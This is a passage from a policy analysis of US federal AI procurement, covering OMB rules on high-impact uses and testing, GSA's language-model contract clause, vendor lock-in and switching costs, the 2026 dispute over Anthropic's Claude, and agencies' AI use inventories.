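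Whether a use is high-impact depends on how much weight staff give the output. An examiner who reads the whole file and then glances at a summary is relying on the file. If her colleague reads only the summary, the AI's output is the principal basis for a decision about someone's benefits. The same chatbot can therefore be high-impact for some examiners' work but not for others'. The office can more easily determine whether the classifier's use is high-impact, because it decides in advance what happens to a claim marked routine.

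Read strictly, the memorandum puts the heavier burden on the chatbot. OMB requires agencies to disclose in a solicitation, when practicable, whether a high-impact use is reasonably likely at any time during the contract. An office that gives a chatbot to claims examiners should probably say that it is. The office would then have to tell vendors what documentation it needs, including enough information to complete an impact assessment, and make sure the contract supports the safeguards for high-impact uses.

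An office that describes its chatbot as a writing aid might list only drafting and summarising as uses, and conclude that neither is high-impact. That conclusion would save the office a good deal of work, and it might be correct at the time of purchase. An office buying the claims classifier would be much less likely to leave claims off its list, because classifying them is the product's purpose.

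### Testing before award, with data the vendor can't see

Agencies must test the products on offer before award as far as practicable. This favors the chatbot, because it already exists and the office could try it on closed claims right away. A custom classifier may not exist until months after the award, so the office could test only a prototype or the vendor's earlier work. The office could instead pay for a small first version and make the rest of the contract depend on the results.

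An agency that runs its own evaluation must use data it has defined. OMB says the agency "should" also hide the data from the vendor and make the data resemble what the system will process in use, but does not require either. Vendors must provide the access and time needed for an evaluation.

Test claims are hard to keep from either vendor, but for different reasons. The classifier's vendor needs the office's old claims as training examples, so the office has to set some aside for testing before it hands over the rest. The chatbot's vendor needs no examples, but if the model runs on the vendor's servers, every test claim passes through them. OMB requires contracts to ban vendors from training publicly or commercially available AI on non-public agency data without the agency's explicit consent. If the vendor complies, that should keep this year's test claims out of the training data for next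 year's model. Drawing new claims for each test is probably safest.

An agency can also let the vendor do the testing, but it must monitor the work closely and, if practicable, get results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce. Contracts must describe the vendor's test procedures, and they can't stop agencies from sharing the results internally. OMB also encourages agencies to require that each new version meet a performance standard before the vendor deploys it, with a return to the old version if it fails.

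An office that relies on the exemption for its word processor may have none of these rights. It could still test the summaries on its own claims, but might be unable to make the vendor explain an error or restore last month's version.

### Safeguards for high-impact uses

M-25-21, OMB's memorandum on the use of AI, sets minimum practices for high-impact uses, and agencies had until April 3, 2026, to put them in place. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) turns them into nine questions about each fully deployed high-impact use:

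- Did the agency test the AI before deploying it?
- Has it completed an impact assessment?
- What effects could the use have, and how did the agency identify them?
- Has anyone reviewed the use independently?
- Does the agency monitor performance, security, privacy and civil rights for harm?
- Do the people who operate the AI get enough training to interpret its output and manage the risks?
- Is there a fail-safe that reduces the risk of significant harm?
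- Can people affected by the outcome appeal?
- How has the agency consulted users and the public?

These questions are sensible, but none requires an agency to report results, and seven are multiple choice. An agency can report that it tested its classifier without reporting how many claims the classifier got wrong.

Some of the practices are easier to apply to the classifier than to the summaries. The classifier's fail-safe could be a rule that sends any claim with an uncertain score to a senior examiner. For a summary, the obvious fail-safe is for the examiner to read the file, which is the work the office wanted to avoid. Appeals are difficult for both, because a claimant who gets a refusal letter may not know that software played a part in the decision.

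An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of the practices for a specific application. The officer must first assess the system's risks in its setting and find in writing that following the practice would either on balance harm people's safety or rights, or unacceptably obstruct the agency's critical work. According to OMB, the agency then has 30 days to report the waiver and must publish a summary with the justification. If the use is too sensitive to publish, the agency must still publish how many practices it waived.

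The second ground can be read fairly broadly, and the officer who applies it also has a duty to promote adoption. The requirement to publish should discourage casual waivers. But the first classification matters more than the waiver rules, because an office that never classifies its chatbot use as high-impact doesn't need a waiver.

### Twenty uses that agencies can report together

Most civilian agencies must send OMB a list of their AI uses each year and publish what they can. For 2025, OMB let them report 20 common uses collectively because it considered it impracticable to list every use of off-the-shelf commercial AI separately. These uses include writing first drafts, improving written communications, summarising long reports, generating code and searching agency information. An agency where hundreds of offices summarise reports with AI can confirm once that it does so.

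Any other use needs its own entry, with up to 23 fields. The agency has to explain what problem the AI is meant to solve, what it produces, who made it, what data was used to train or evaluate it, and whether it uses personal information. For a deployed high-impact use, the agency must also answer the nine questions above, which brings the total to 32 fields, though not every field applies to every use.

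The shared list favours general assistants because they can do most of the jobs on it, but OMB defined it by use, not by type of model. Several of the jobs, such as unlocking phones by face recognition or cataloguing a storage room, suit narrow systems. Sorting incoming email is also on the list, so the benefits office might not need a separate entry for a commercial letter sorter if the letters arrived by email. It would need one for its custom claims classifier, since sorting claims is not among the 20 uses.

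Filling in 23 fields probably takes an official a few hours, which is trivial next to a two-year procurement. Public attention may be a larger burden for the office. A published entry about a system that sorts disability claims invites questions from journalists, advocates and Congress, unlike a line confirming that staff summarise documents with AI.

OMB limits the shared list by requiring agencies to report every high-impact use individually, whatever the product. Agencies must also list AI embedded in other software, so the exemption in M-25-22 doesn't remove the word processor from the inventory. If examiners decide claims from the word processor's summaries, the agency must complete the same 32 fields as it would for the classifier. OMB also tells agencies to include a use when in doubt. On paper, then, the inventory treats the three products equally for high-impact uses. The Defense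 Department doesn't have to file an inventory, so GenAI.mil has no individual or shared entry.

### How would a reviewer find out?

The limit works only if someone knows about the high-impact use. The classifier's purpose is in its contract, its budget line and probably its name, whereas a chatbot's contract shows only that the office bought a chatbot. An examiner might ask the chatbot to summarise a claim, which looks much like one of the 20 common uses, and then type, "Does she qualify?" That question could turn the conversation into a high-impact use without a new contract or a new system. OMB doesn't tell agencies how to look for uses that staff haven't declared.

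The simplest method is to ask examiners, but they have reasons to say little. An examiner who admits she decides claims from summaries may expect a reprimand, and her manager can expect to be asked nine more questions.

Chat logs would be more reliable. If the office runs its own platform, a reviewer could search the logs for claim numbers without reading everyone's conversations. The search would show which claims went into the chatbot, but not whether the examiner also read the file, and it would miss anyone using a personal account. The classifier leaves a much better record. A reviewer can compare each label with the final decision to see how often examiners disagree with it. If they never do, they are probably deciding claims by the label alone.

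A reviewer could also draw decided claims at random and ask the examiner to show how she reached each decision. If undeclared chatbot use affected 5% of decisions, a sample of 59 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one affected decision. The reviewer would still have to recognise it, perhaps by noticing that the written reasons repeat a mistake that appears in a summary but not in the file.

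### A contract clause that applies only to language models

GSA has written one rule that clearly burdens general products more than narrow ones. Its clause on safeguarding government data in large language models, GSAR 552.239-7001, took effect on October 19, 2026, according to the legal blog Inside Government Contracts. GSA can add the clause to its own contracts, including the Schedule.

The first draft, from March, would have treated the benefits office's three products much more alike. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) told contracting officers to put the clause in all contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities", which would have included a simple classifier. Companies objected, and GSA delayed adding the clause to the Schedule and extended the comment period to April 3, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming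 MAS Refresh* (2026).

*GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that GSA published a new version of the clause on June 17 and narrowed it to language models that process government data. *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists concessions to vendors, including protection for trade secrets, a limit on what a contractor would owe for decommissioning a system, and a chance to fix problems before termination. The June draft also had exceptions for commercial products with embedded AI and for incidental language-model functions, according to PubKGroup.

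Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that still had major objections to the revised clause (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). PSC (2026), a contractors' association, welcomed several changes but asked GSA to phase the clause in and reduce the cost of complying. It also said it would be unworkable to pass some of the clause's duties down to developers of open-weight models, who publish their models' parameters for anyone to use.

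The final clause expressly includes document and productivity tools. It applies where a language model is a material feature of what the government buys and government data goes into or comes out of it, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The word processor that M-25-22 probably exempts could therefore fall under GSA's clause if the office buys it through GSA. The custom classifier would not, unless its developer built it on a language model, in which case the clause would apply even if the classifier did only one job.

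A contractor has seven calendar days to tell the government about a material change that makes the model noticeably more biased, weakens its safeguards, or makes its answers less accurate or truthful. According to Zava's *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026), the notice must explain the purpose of the change and how the contractor evaluated it. The seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so the office may have been using the worse model for weeks before it is notified. The contractor has 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause.

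When a contractor replaces a model, it must make reasonable efforts to let agencies use the old and new versions side by side. Zava puts the minimum overlap at 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. One tester could recheck a single-purpose letter sorter in just over six working days, which fits either window. Rechecking a chatbot with 20 consequential uses would take about 1,000 hours. Since 15 calendar days contain about 11 working days, the office would need about a dozen full-time testers to finish within the shorter window. If another company controls the model, the contractor need only pass on that company's notice within five business days and use its best efforts to provide access to the new model as soon as it can.

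The clause lets the government run its own automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chooses, on the system as its staff use it. The contractor must use its best efforts to supply the tools. This would have given FEMA part of what it lacked when it bought its hazard-planning tool through the Schedule. But FEMA wanted the vendor to do the testing, and the clause mainly helps agencies that can test for themselves.

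**Suspension.** The government can suspend use of the model at any time. Will reports that the June draft allowed suspension only until the contractor had dealt with the performance problems. The office can use this power only if its examiners can still work without summaries, so it should keep a manual procedure ready.

If the government terminates an order because the contractor failed to perform, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs is capped at 25% of the order's value, so the government can recover the least on orders with the lowest introductory prices. For a $200,000 order, the cap is $50,000. If the same cap applied to Gemini's promotional price of 47 cents, the contractor would owe at most about 12 cents. Orders that charge by use, with no minimum, could also be worth very little in their first months.

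These terms offset the rules that favour general products, but probably only modestly. As with security approvals, a large vendor can spread the cost of complying over many users. A small firm that builds a claims sorter on someone else's model has to vet its subcontractors, document what it did and pass on notices, perhaps for only one customer. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a trade group, warned that parts of the final clause could discourage technology companies from selling to the government, according to *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026).

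Terms that burden the vendor can also help the buyer. An office that orders a chatbot from the Schedule can get testing rights that are already written and that override any conflicting terms of service, while an office that buys a classifier has to write its own. M-25-22 requires testing terms in both contracts, but FEMA's experience shows that a buyer in a hurry can easily end up without the terms it wants.

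### Rules about "unbiased" models

A July 2025 executive order also bars agencies from buying language models that don't follow "unbiased AI principles", and OMB issued guidance in December 2025 on how to carry out the order. GSA removed most references to these principles from its final clause, but contractors must still provide related documentation and testing methods on request. The government can also test a model for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, found that phrase unclear, according to Will.

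A classifier that can answer only "routine" or "complex" can hardly express an ideology, so these rules again apply mainly to general models. They do little to help the benefits office choose between a classifier and a chatbot, because a chatbot that gives balanced answers about politics could still leave the doctor's letter out of a summary.

### What vendors volunteer

An office without testers may rely on documents that vendors write about their own products. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) studied how much these documents reveal by examining the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions about matters such as a system's purpose, training data and performance. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, asks vendors to complete it.

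The team collected all 39 completed forms submitted by October 2025. Two researchers independently scored the answers as minimal, partial or substantive, using a scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, and settled disagreements by discussion. The team also interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public agencies, for about 20 hours in total.

Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for. Sixteen of the 39 forms got the top score for intended use and its limits, but 22 got the lowest score for training data. One vendor wrote only that it had trained its system on "tens of thousands of images".

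Reporting on performance was no better. Of the 39 forms, 21 gave no results, though 18 of those named a measure such as accuracy. Others gave a number that a buyer could hardly use, such as 90% accuracy "based on internal testing". None of the evaluations used public data, so nobody could compare two products on the same cases. One vendor reported a 70% to 90% reduction in the time staff spent writing reports, which is useful to know but doesn't measure the quality of the reports.

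The interviews help explain why. The coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry, so many vendors saw the form as advertising and worried about revealing sensitive information to competitors. Some buyers didn't want technical detail either. One finance specialist said they cared only about how a system solved the problem, not how it was programmed. The coalition's reviewers mainly checked that vendors had answered the questions, not that the answers were right.

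Vendors filled in these forms voluntarily and mostly for the public, so they might disclose more in a confidential bid. The study by Kuehnert and colleagues covers state and local governments. The products included both chatbots and more specialised tools, such as software for reviewing building permits, but the study did not compare general models with narrow systems. The team also volunteered with the coalition, which gave it good access but made it less of an outsider.

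The results still matter for federal agencies that let vendors do the testing. OMB wants test reports that someone else could reproduce, and few of these vendors volunteered anything close. An agency will probably get such a report only if it makes one a condition of award. Kuehnert and colleagues think the forms are more useful for starting a conversation. A buyer who reads "90% accuracy" can at least ask which cases the vendor tested.

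### Validating each use, whatever the product

OMB could remove much of the unevenness by basing the duty to test on how a product is used. Before staff rely on an AI output as a principal basis for a decision about someone's rights, safety or benefits, the agency would have to validate that use. The duty would be the same for a classifier, a chatbot and an AI feature in a word processor. M-25-21 already comes close to this for uses that agencies recognise as high-impact. OMB would also need to extend M-25-22's testing rights to products that are currently exempt when staff use them for such decisions, and to ask agencies for test results as well as a yes-or-no answer.

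The benefits office could use the same closed claims to test all three products. For the classifier, it would compare each label with the judgement of an experienced examiner. For the summaries, the examiner would first list the facts that decided each claim, and a summary would fail if it omitted or misstated any of them. Preparing these lists would take longer than marking labels, but it would let the office count how many summaries failed. The office would then record in the inventory each product, its version, the number of claims tested and the number of errors.

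The general model would keep its real advantages under this rule. The office could still buy it quickly, use it for low-risk work without formal tests, and add a consequential use whenever the model passed the tests for that use. The office would pay to test each consequential use, as it would with separate narrow systems.

A stricter rule would also give staff more reason to hide what they do. OMB could reduce that risk by letting agencies share test designs and having a central team help small offices. Managers could set a period for examiners to declare existing uses without penalty. If an examiner admits that she has been deciding claims from summaries, the office learns which test to run first, and punishing her would discourage her colleagues from coming forward.

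## Dependence on a vendor after adoption

Suppose the benefits office's staff have used a general assistant for two years and now rely on it for 20 tasks. A rival assistant costs less, and a small company sells a narrow claims classifier that makes fewer mistakes. Moving to either would take money and staff time, so the office may stay with its first vendor even if it would choose differently when starting afresh.

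### What builds up around an assistant

Switching vendors is difficult partly because staff have put work into the current tool. They have written prompts that produce letters in the right tone, and combined some of them into workflows where one prompt pulls the dates out of a claim and the next drafts a reply. Another model may respond differently to the same prompts, so someone has to check each one and perhaps rewrite it. The office has also connected the assistant to its case files, and a new product would need its own connections.

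With invented but plausible figures, moving to another general assistant might cost the office this much:

| Work | Assumption | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite prompts and workflows | 40, at 3 hours each | 120 |
| Reconnect data | 5 systems, at 60 hours each | 300 |
| Retrain staff | 200 people, at 2 hours each | 400 |
| Repeat validation | 20 jobs, 299 cases each, 10 minutes per case | About 1,000 |

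The total is about 1,820 hours of staff time, or $109,000 at $60 an hour. If the office plans three years ahead, its current vendor can charge about $36,000 a year more than an equally good rival before the office would save money by leaving.

More than half of the cost of switching vendors is validation, so an office that tests its assistant carefully will find it harder to leave than one that never tested. The careful office can reduce this cost by storing every test case with its correct answer. For a job like sorting letters, a computer can then compare a new model's answers with the stored ones, so staff don't have to repeat the marking.

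The loss of staff skills is harder to price. If the clerks who used to sort letters have moved to other work, the office can't easily go back to sorting by hand while it switches systems. It also has fewer people who can tell whether a new system's answers are right.

### Why nobody prices the narrow system

The same investments make staff more likely to use the assistant for the next task. Suppose a manager wants software to mark claims as routine or complex. Staff already have the assistant open, so they try it first. It can already read the claim files, while a narrow classifier would need a new connection and perhaps its own security approval. Staff can adapt the letter-sorting prompt in an afternoon and don't need another training course.

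The manager may also conclude from the assistant's good results on letters that it doesn't need a separate test on claims. If the examiners no longer classify claims themselves, they may struggle to write the task statement that a vendor of a narrow system would need to make an offer.

The office never asks for a quote on a narrow system, so no one decides against one, and auditors have no record of a comparison to examine.

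This can happen even in an agency that counts every cost. In the earlier invented example, an agency with five tasks would pay $300,000 a year less for narrow systems than for one general model. But agencies rarely choose for five tasks at once. Once the agency has committed $600,000 to buying and licensing the general model, each further task adds $220,000 in validation and errors, while a narrow system for the same task would cost $280,000. The agency therefore saves $60,000 each time it gives the general model another task, even though narrow systems for all five would have cost less in total.

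The agency can stop paying the licence fee at renewal, but it would then have to pay to switch. Narrow systems would save it $900,000 over three years, before switching costs. If switching costs more than $180,000 per task, the agency should keep the general model.

Paying by use weakens this effect. If the vendor charges $50,000 per task instead of a flat licence fee, the next task costs $270,000 on the assistant, barely less than on the narrow system. Under the newer OneGov deals, OpenAI and Anthropic charge by use, so agencies should have less reason to add tasks just because they have already bought a licence.

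### Data rights at FEMA and Maven

A custom narrow system can be harder to leave than a general model. Most general models accept text and return text, so software written for one can often call another with fairly small changes. If the benefits office had used a general model only to sort letters into 12 categories, it could switch to a rival model and rerun the 299 test cases in about 50 hours. A custom classifier has no ready-made substitute, so if the contractor owns the code and the trained model, the office may have to pay someone to build another from scratch.

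GAO's evidence on data rights supports this argument, because its two main examples are fairly specialised systems. FEMA officials couldn't share the output of their tool for finding damaged buildings with other federal agencies or states, because they had not obtained the necessary data rights when they awarded the contract. They expected such sharing to become key to disaster recovery.

National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency officials on Maven, the target-finding programme, struggled to work out before awarding contracts which rights they needed to keep future purchases competitive. Even after holding a two-day summit for legal, programme and contracting staff, they wanted more training on contract clauses for AI. The Defense Department had already learned from its weapons systems that lacking data rights can make equipment more expensive to maintain and forces less ready.

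Under federal rules, the government's rights to a system depend partly on who paid to develop it. An agency that funds a custom classifier can negotiate for the code and the trained model, whereas buying a ChatGPT licence won't give it the underlying model.

Officials from some of the more established programmes told GAO that the government should prioritise owning its data over acquiring algorithms. If the benefits office owns its sorted letters, another company can use them to train a replacement classifier. With only the finished classifier, the office can keep using it but may be unable to improve it.

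An agency can easily swap one general model for another only if it controls the software around the model. An office-wide assistant comes with the vendor's own chat history, connections and administrative controls, which take more than a few lines of code to move. A GSA official told GAO that agencies should avoid committing to the AI equivalents of AltaVista or Ask Jeeves, search engines that lost out to Google. An assistant would be much harder to leave after two years than AltaVista was, because staff would have built their work inside it.

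### The order to stop using Claude

In 2026 the federal government ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, which tested how easily they could leave a vendor. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from a court opinion. The Department of War wanted its AI contracts to permit any lawful use. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", and in late February it refused to drop those limits.

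President Trump accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the government and banned its products across all agencies. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. On March 6 the Defense Department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days. Civilian agencies also began dropping them, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026).

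Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached different results on separate designations:

- **District court in California.** Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures while the case continued, and on August 27 ruled most of them unlawful. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it proper notice. She also wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice".
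- **Appeals court in Washington, D.C.** On September 25 a panel ruled 2–1 for the department under a different law. The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national security work, as Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reported. Anthropic disagreed with the decision.

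On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The litigation was ongoing in late October. Neither ruling requires the Department of War to buy Claude, and civilian agencies can order it again through OneGov.

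Little public evidence shows how long replacement took. Huamani wrote on September 25, after the 180 days had run out, that the appeals ruling let the Pentagon "continue to remove" Claude, which hints that the work was unfinished. Lin's temporary order may have slowed it. The department had alternatives because it had signed agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI when it signed one with Anthropic.

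### Two tools at the health department

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) is a better example of switching because it used Claude in two ways. One was inside Elsa, a chatbot at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). After the ban, the FDA began moving Elsa to Google's Gemini, according to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026), which gives no completion date or cost. Because Elsa was the agency's own chatbot running on another company's model, the FDA could in principle change the model while staff kept a familiar tool.

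The other was Claude, which HHS had given to its whole workforce in December 2025. On October 19, 2026, with the $1 deal about to expire, the department announced that it intended to give Anthropic an interim contract without competition. It argued that only Claude could meet its needs, which included chat, drafting, summaries, data analysis, access to applications and administrative controls. Several vendors offer most of these. HHS explained that "the requirement is continuity of the existing Claude deployment", which by definition no other vendor could satisfy.

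Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who had warned about OneGov renewals, told FedScoop that the notice looked like an admission of dependence. She summed up the department's reasoning as "this is going to be a pain, so let's just keep it going". HHS did not respond to FedScoop's questions.

The notice is weaker evidence of lock-in than it looks. Officials who want to skip a competition have to argue that only one company can meet their needs, so they have a reason to overstate how hard switching would be. Staff may also prefer Claude. HHS described the award as a limited bridge to a competition among several vendors. Still, an agency that had used a product for only ten months chose to defend a no-bid contract rather than interrupt the service.

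The ban was also a less demanding test than it first appears, because many agencies evidently never had to finish switching. Lin ruled against Anthropic on its claims about some agencies because those agencies had taken either no action on the ban or only temporary measures. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA to bring Claude to all levels* (2026) reported that weekly users of the company's government product had risen about eightfold since February, the month of the ban.

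Elsa moved from one general model to another, and HHS's planned competition is for "frontier" models, so a company selling a narrow document sorter probably wouldn't qualify. HHS could have used the interruption to ask which of its staff's tasks needed a chatbot at all. Its notice doesn't indicate that it did, though replacing one chatbot with another is a natural choice.

### USAi and the choice of several vendors

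GSA's USAi platform, which offers models from several companies, should make it easier for agencies to leave any one vendor. GSA handles purchasing, security approval and testing. Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, called this the "boring work" that lets agencies "just rapidly turn the key", according to FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (2026).

GSA launched USAi as a free service in August 2025 and began charging for it in September 2026. Agencies now pay a platform fee plus the cost of their model usage. Palmer said GSA still aimed to pass on its OneGov savings.

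Suppose the benefits office uses USAi and one vendor doubles its price. The office can move a task to another model without signing a new contract, seeking a new security approval or teaching staff a new product. It would avoid most of the 700 hours for retraining and new data connections in the table of switching costs. It would still have to check its prompts and repeat its validation.

GSA's own tests can't replace that validation because GSA doesn't have the benefits office's letters, though they help the USAi team judge whether a new model version is worth its price. Palmer also argued that AI advances so fast that lengthy trials can become pointless. That is a reasonable objection to year-long pilots, but an office can run a 299-letter test in about a week.

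USAi does not reduce dependence on general models, and may increase it. An office that brings a new task to the platform can choose among several approved, ready-to-use general models, while a narrow classifier would still have to be bought and connected separately. Competition among the general models also makes the office's choice look thorough. GSA could change this fairly easily by adding narrow products and confined deployments to the platform and listing them by task.

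Agencies that adopt USAi also come to depend on GSA. If GSA raised the platform fee or removed a model, the change would affect every agency using the platform at once.

### Which of OMB's protections work?

OMB's purchasing memorandum, M-25-22, requires AI contracts to include terms that reduce the risk of lock-in, but lets agencies choose which protections to use. Several of the suggested protections assume that the agency can take the system with it when it leaves the vendor. Agencies can't do this with most leading general models because they never hold the model's parameters, or weights. Staff send text to the vendor's servers and receive an answer.

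| Protection | Custom narrow system | General model on a vendor's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Data portability | Works | Works |
| Model portability | Works if the contract grants it | Fails |
| Knowledge transfer | Works | Works for the set-up, not for the model |
| Rights to code and models | Cover whatever the contractor builds | Cover only what the contractor builds around the model |
| Clear licensing | Works | Works until access ends |
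| Transparent pricing | Works | Works |

The office can ask for its prompts, files, chat logs and outputs in a format that another product can read. OMB wants agencies to store data so that they or another vendor can reuse it without paying for burdensome conversions. If the vendor has trained the model further on the office's letters, the vendor will usually keep the adjusted model, so the office should keep the letters and labels used in that training.

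An open-weight model is the main exception to vendor dependence, because an agency can keep a copy and pay a different company to run it. The agency could also keep the exact version it tested in use for years, though it would miss improvements and need someone to maintain the model.

A departing vendor can explain how it connected the assistant to the case files and hand over its test scripts. OMB also suggests favouring vendors that document the decisions they made in developing the underlying model. Companies that treat those decisions as trade secrets are unlikely to share much, and a rival with a different model could hardly use the documentation.

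Clear licensing terms, which FEMA lacked, can settle who owns a system's outputs and who may see them, but they can't keep a vendor's servers running. OMB tells agencies to keep the parts needed to operate and monitor a system available for as long as necessary. For a hosted model, though, the most an agency can realistically get is a long notice period and time to use the old and new models side by side.

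OMB encourages agencies to prefer vendors that charge uniform, public prices and don't use spending minimums, bulk deals or exclusive discounts that push agencies to concentrate their spending. The newer OneGov deals have no spending minimum. The $1 offers had public prices but fit OMB's advice poorly, because they gave a whole agency a strong reason to settle on one product.

OMB designed these protections to help agencies switch vendors. A benefits office could include all of them and move smoothly from Claude to Gemini without ever asking what a narrow classifier would cost.

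### Exit terms to secure before adoption

An agency should negotiate its exit before staff start to rely on the product, while it can still walk away cheaply. For a general assistant, the contract should include:

- **Export.** The agency can download its prompts, files, logs and settings in an open format at any time, and for at least 90 days after the contract ends.
- **Outputs.** The agency can share outputs with other agencies and future vendors, and can use them, once staff have corrected them, to train a different system.
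- **Notice.** The vendor gives at least six months' warning before it retires a model or leaves the market, unless a security problem or a court order makes that impossible.
- **Permitted uses.** The contract lists the uses that the vendor prohibits and sets out how either side can ask to change the list.
- **Transition.** The agency can extend the service month by month at the existing price while it runs a competition.

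The right to train other models on the assistant's outputs helps narrow systems the most. If the assistant sorts 100,000 letters a year and staff correct its mistakes, the office will soon have a large set of labelled examples that another company could use to build a cheap classifier. Vendors may restrict training other AI on their models' outputs, so the office should get this permission in writing.

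The clause on permitted uses might not have prevented the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, because they disagreed about which uses to permit. But an agency that knows a vendor's limits before adoption can choose another supplier for the prohibited work, rather than discover the conflict once thousands of staff depend on the tool. A transition term would have let HHS keep Claude running during its competition without claiming that only Claude met its needs.

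The office also needs to set aside money to cover the cost of leaving the vendor, because GSA's language-model clause caps what a contractor owes for decommissioning at a quarter of the order's value. A reasonable first estimate would be $109,200, which is the 1,820 hours at $60 an hour.

For a custom narrow system, the office should obtain the code, the trained model and the labelled data, or at least the data if the vendor charges too much for the rest. It should also have someone other than the vendor install and run the system once before the final payment, because files that only the original contractor can use do little to help the office change vendors.

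Finally, the office should test how hard it would be to leave its vendor. Once a year, before the renewal date, it could run its stored test cases through a rival general model and ask at least one narrow vendor for a quote on the task where mistakes do the most harm. It should compare that quote with the assistant's full cost for the task and list the switching cost separately, so that the manager can see how much that cost contributes to the case for staying.

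## What the federal record shows

General models have spread fast in civilian federal agencies, mostly in office work, but there are few signs so far that they are replacing narrow systems. The best public evidence is the inventory of AI uses that these agencies publish each year. If purchasing incentives push agencies strongly toward general models, those models should be taking a growing share of the jobs that narrow systems could do, and agencies might also be retiring narrow systems to make way for them.

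### The 2025 inventory

Agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025 and classed 445 of them as high-impact, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. Of the 3,611, 102 ran on a version of Microsoft's Copilot and 25 on Anthropic's Claude. These two products, among the best-known general ones, account for at most 3.5% of the list, but agencies report most of their everyday chatbot use in a separate file.

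Federal AI uses have grown about 69% since 2024, based on the 2,133 entries in the government's consolidated file for that year. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives the same figure. GovExec put the growth at 105% because it started from 1,757 uses.

Many entries don't describe a working system that an agency bought. About 9% of the uses were already retired, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Brookings found that nearly 60% of the uses with a stated stage of development were pilots or still in preparation.

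### How many uses are general?

For 2025, agencies had to choose each entry's type of AI from a fixed list. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) uses those choices to sort 1,140 entries into three groups. The last column shows the shares without science entries, for reasons explained below with NASA's figures.

| Type of AI | All 1,140 entries | Without science |
|---|---|---|
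| Predictive models | 46.6% | 38% |
| Computer vision | 16.5% | 18% |
| Generative AI | 36.9% | 44% |

Most predictive models and computer vision systems are narrow, so narrow systems probably make up more than half of these entries. Outside science, though, generative AI is the largest group.

These shares are rough. Castellacci could only use entries that listed both the topic and who developed the system, and agencies had to report the developer only for pilots and deployed systems. The count therefore misses many planned projects. In 2024, more than half of the generative uses that GAO examined were still being planned, bought or developed, so generative AI's share of future systems may be higher. A generative system can also have a single purpose, as FEMA's hazard-planning tool did.

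Castellacci also left out natural language processing and agentic AI because neither fits a single group. Natural language processing covers software that reads or sorts text, the tasks where general models compete most directly with narrow ones. A claims classifier and a chatbot limited to sorting claims could both appear under that label.

*Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) points out that agencies didn't have to report the type of AI in 2024, so nobody can repeat this count for that year. The nearest substitute is GAO's 2025 audit of generative AI at 11 agencies. Generative AI rose from 6% of those agencies' AI uses in 2023 to 25% in 2024. Their other AI uses also grew, from 539 to 828. Generative AI accounted for 46% of the overall growth.

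Part of that shift came from a change in reporting. At the Department of Energy, GAO counted 16 generative uses in 2023 and 26 in 2024, while other uses fell from 162 to 53. Officials explained that new guidance had clarified which research projects to list, so the drop doesn't show that chatbots pushed out narrow systems. NASA's total fell for the same reason. Without those two agencies, generative AI's share of the growth drops to 37%.

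That is still a lot for a technology that made up about 4% of the other nine agencies' uses a year earlier. But this growth came before OMB's 2025 memoranda and the $1 deals, so neither can have caused it. Older rules, such as the preference for commercial products, may have contributed. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT came out in late 2022 and gave agencies something new to try.

Agencies also seem to match the type of AI to the work. Das and colleagues found that classical machine learning, which mostly means predictive models, made up 70% of science entries and just over half of cybersecurity entries. Generative AI made up 58% of information technology entries and 58% of human resources entries. Computer vision was most common in health and law enforcement. This pattern would appear if offices simply chose suitable tools, but it could also appear if incentives had moved a few jobs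 in each field from a narrow system to a general one.

### What the count leaves out

Das and colleagues report that 37 of 45 agencies named Copilot in the separate file for common uses of commercial AI. The share of agencies that reported using commercial AI to summarise long reports rose from 39% in 2024 to 87% in 2025. Some of that rise is due to the new format, which let an agency answer once for all its offices.

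Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that more than three-quarters of the large CFO Act agencies had each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025, FedScoop reported. An assistant with 10,000 users may get one line in the separate file, while a research model with a single user gets a full entry. Counting entries therefore understates the use of general models, especially where they have the most users. Much of this undercounted use is drafting and summarising, though, and few agencies would have bought narrow systems for that.

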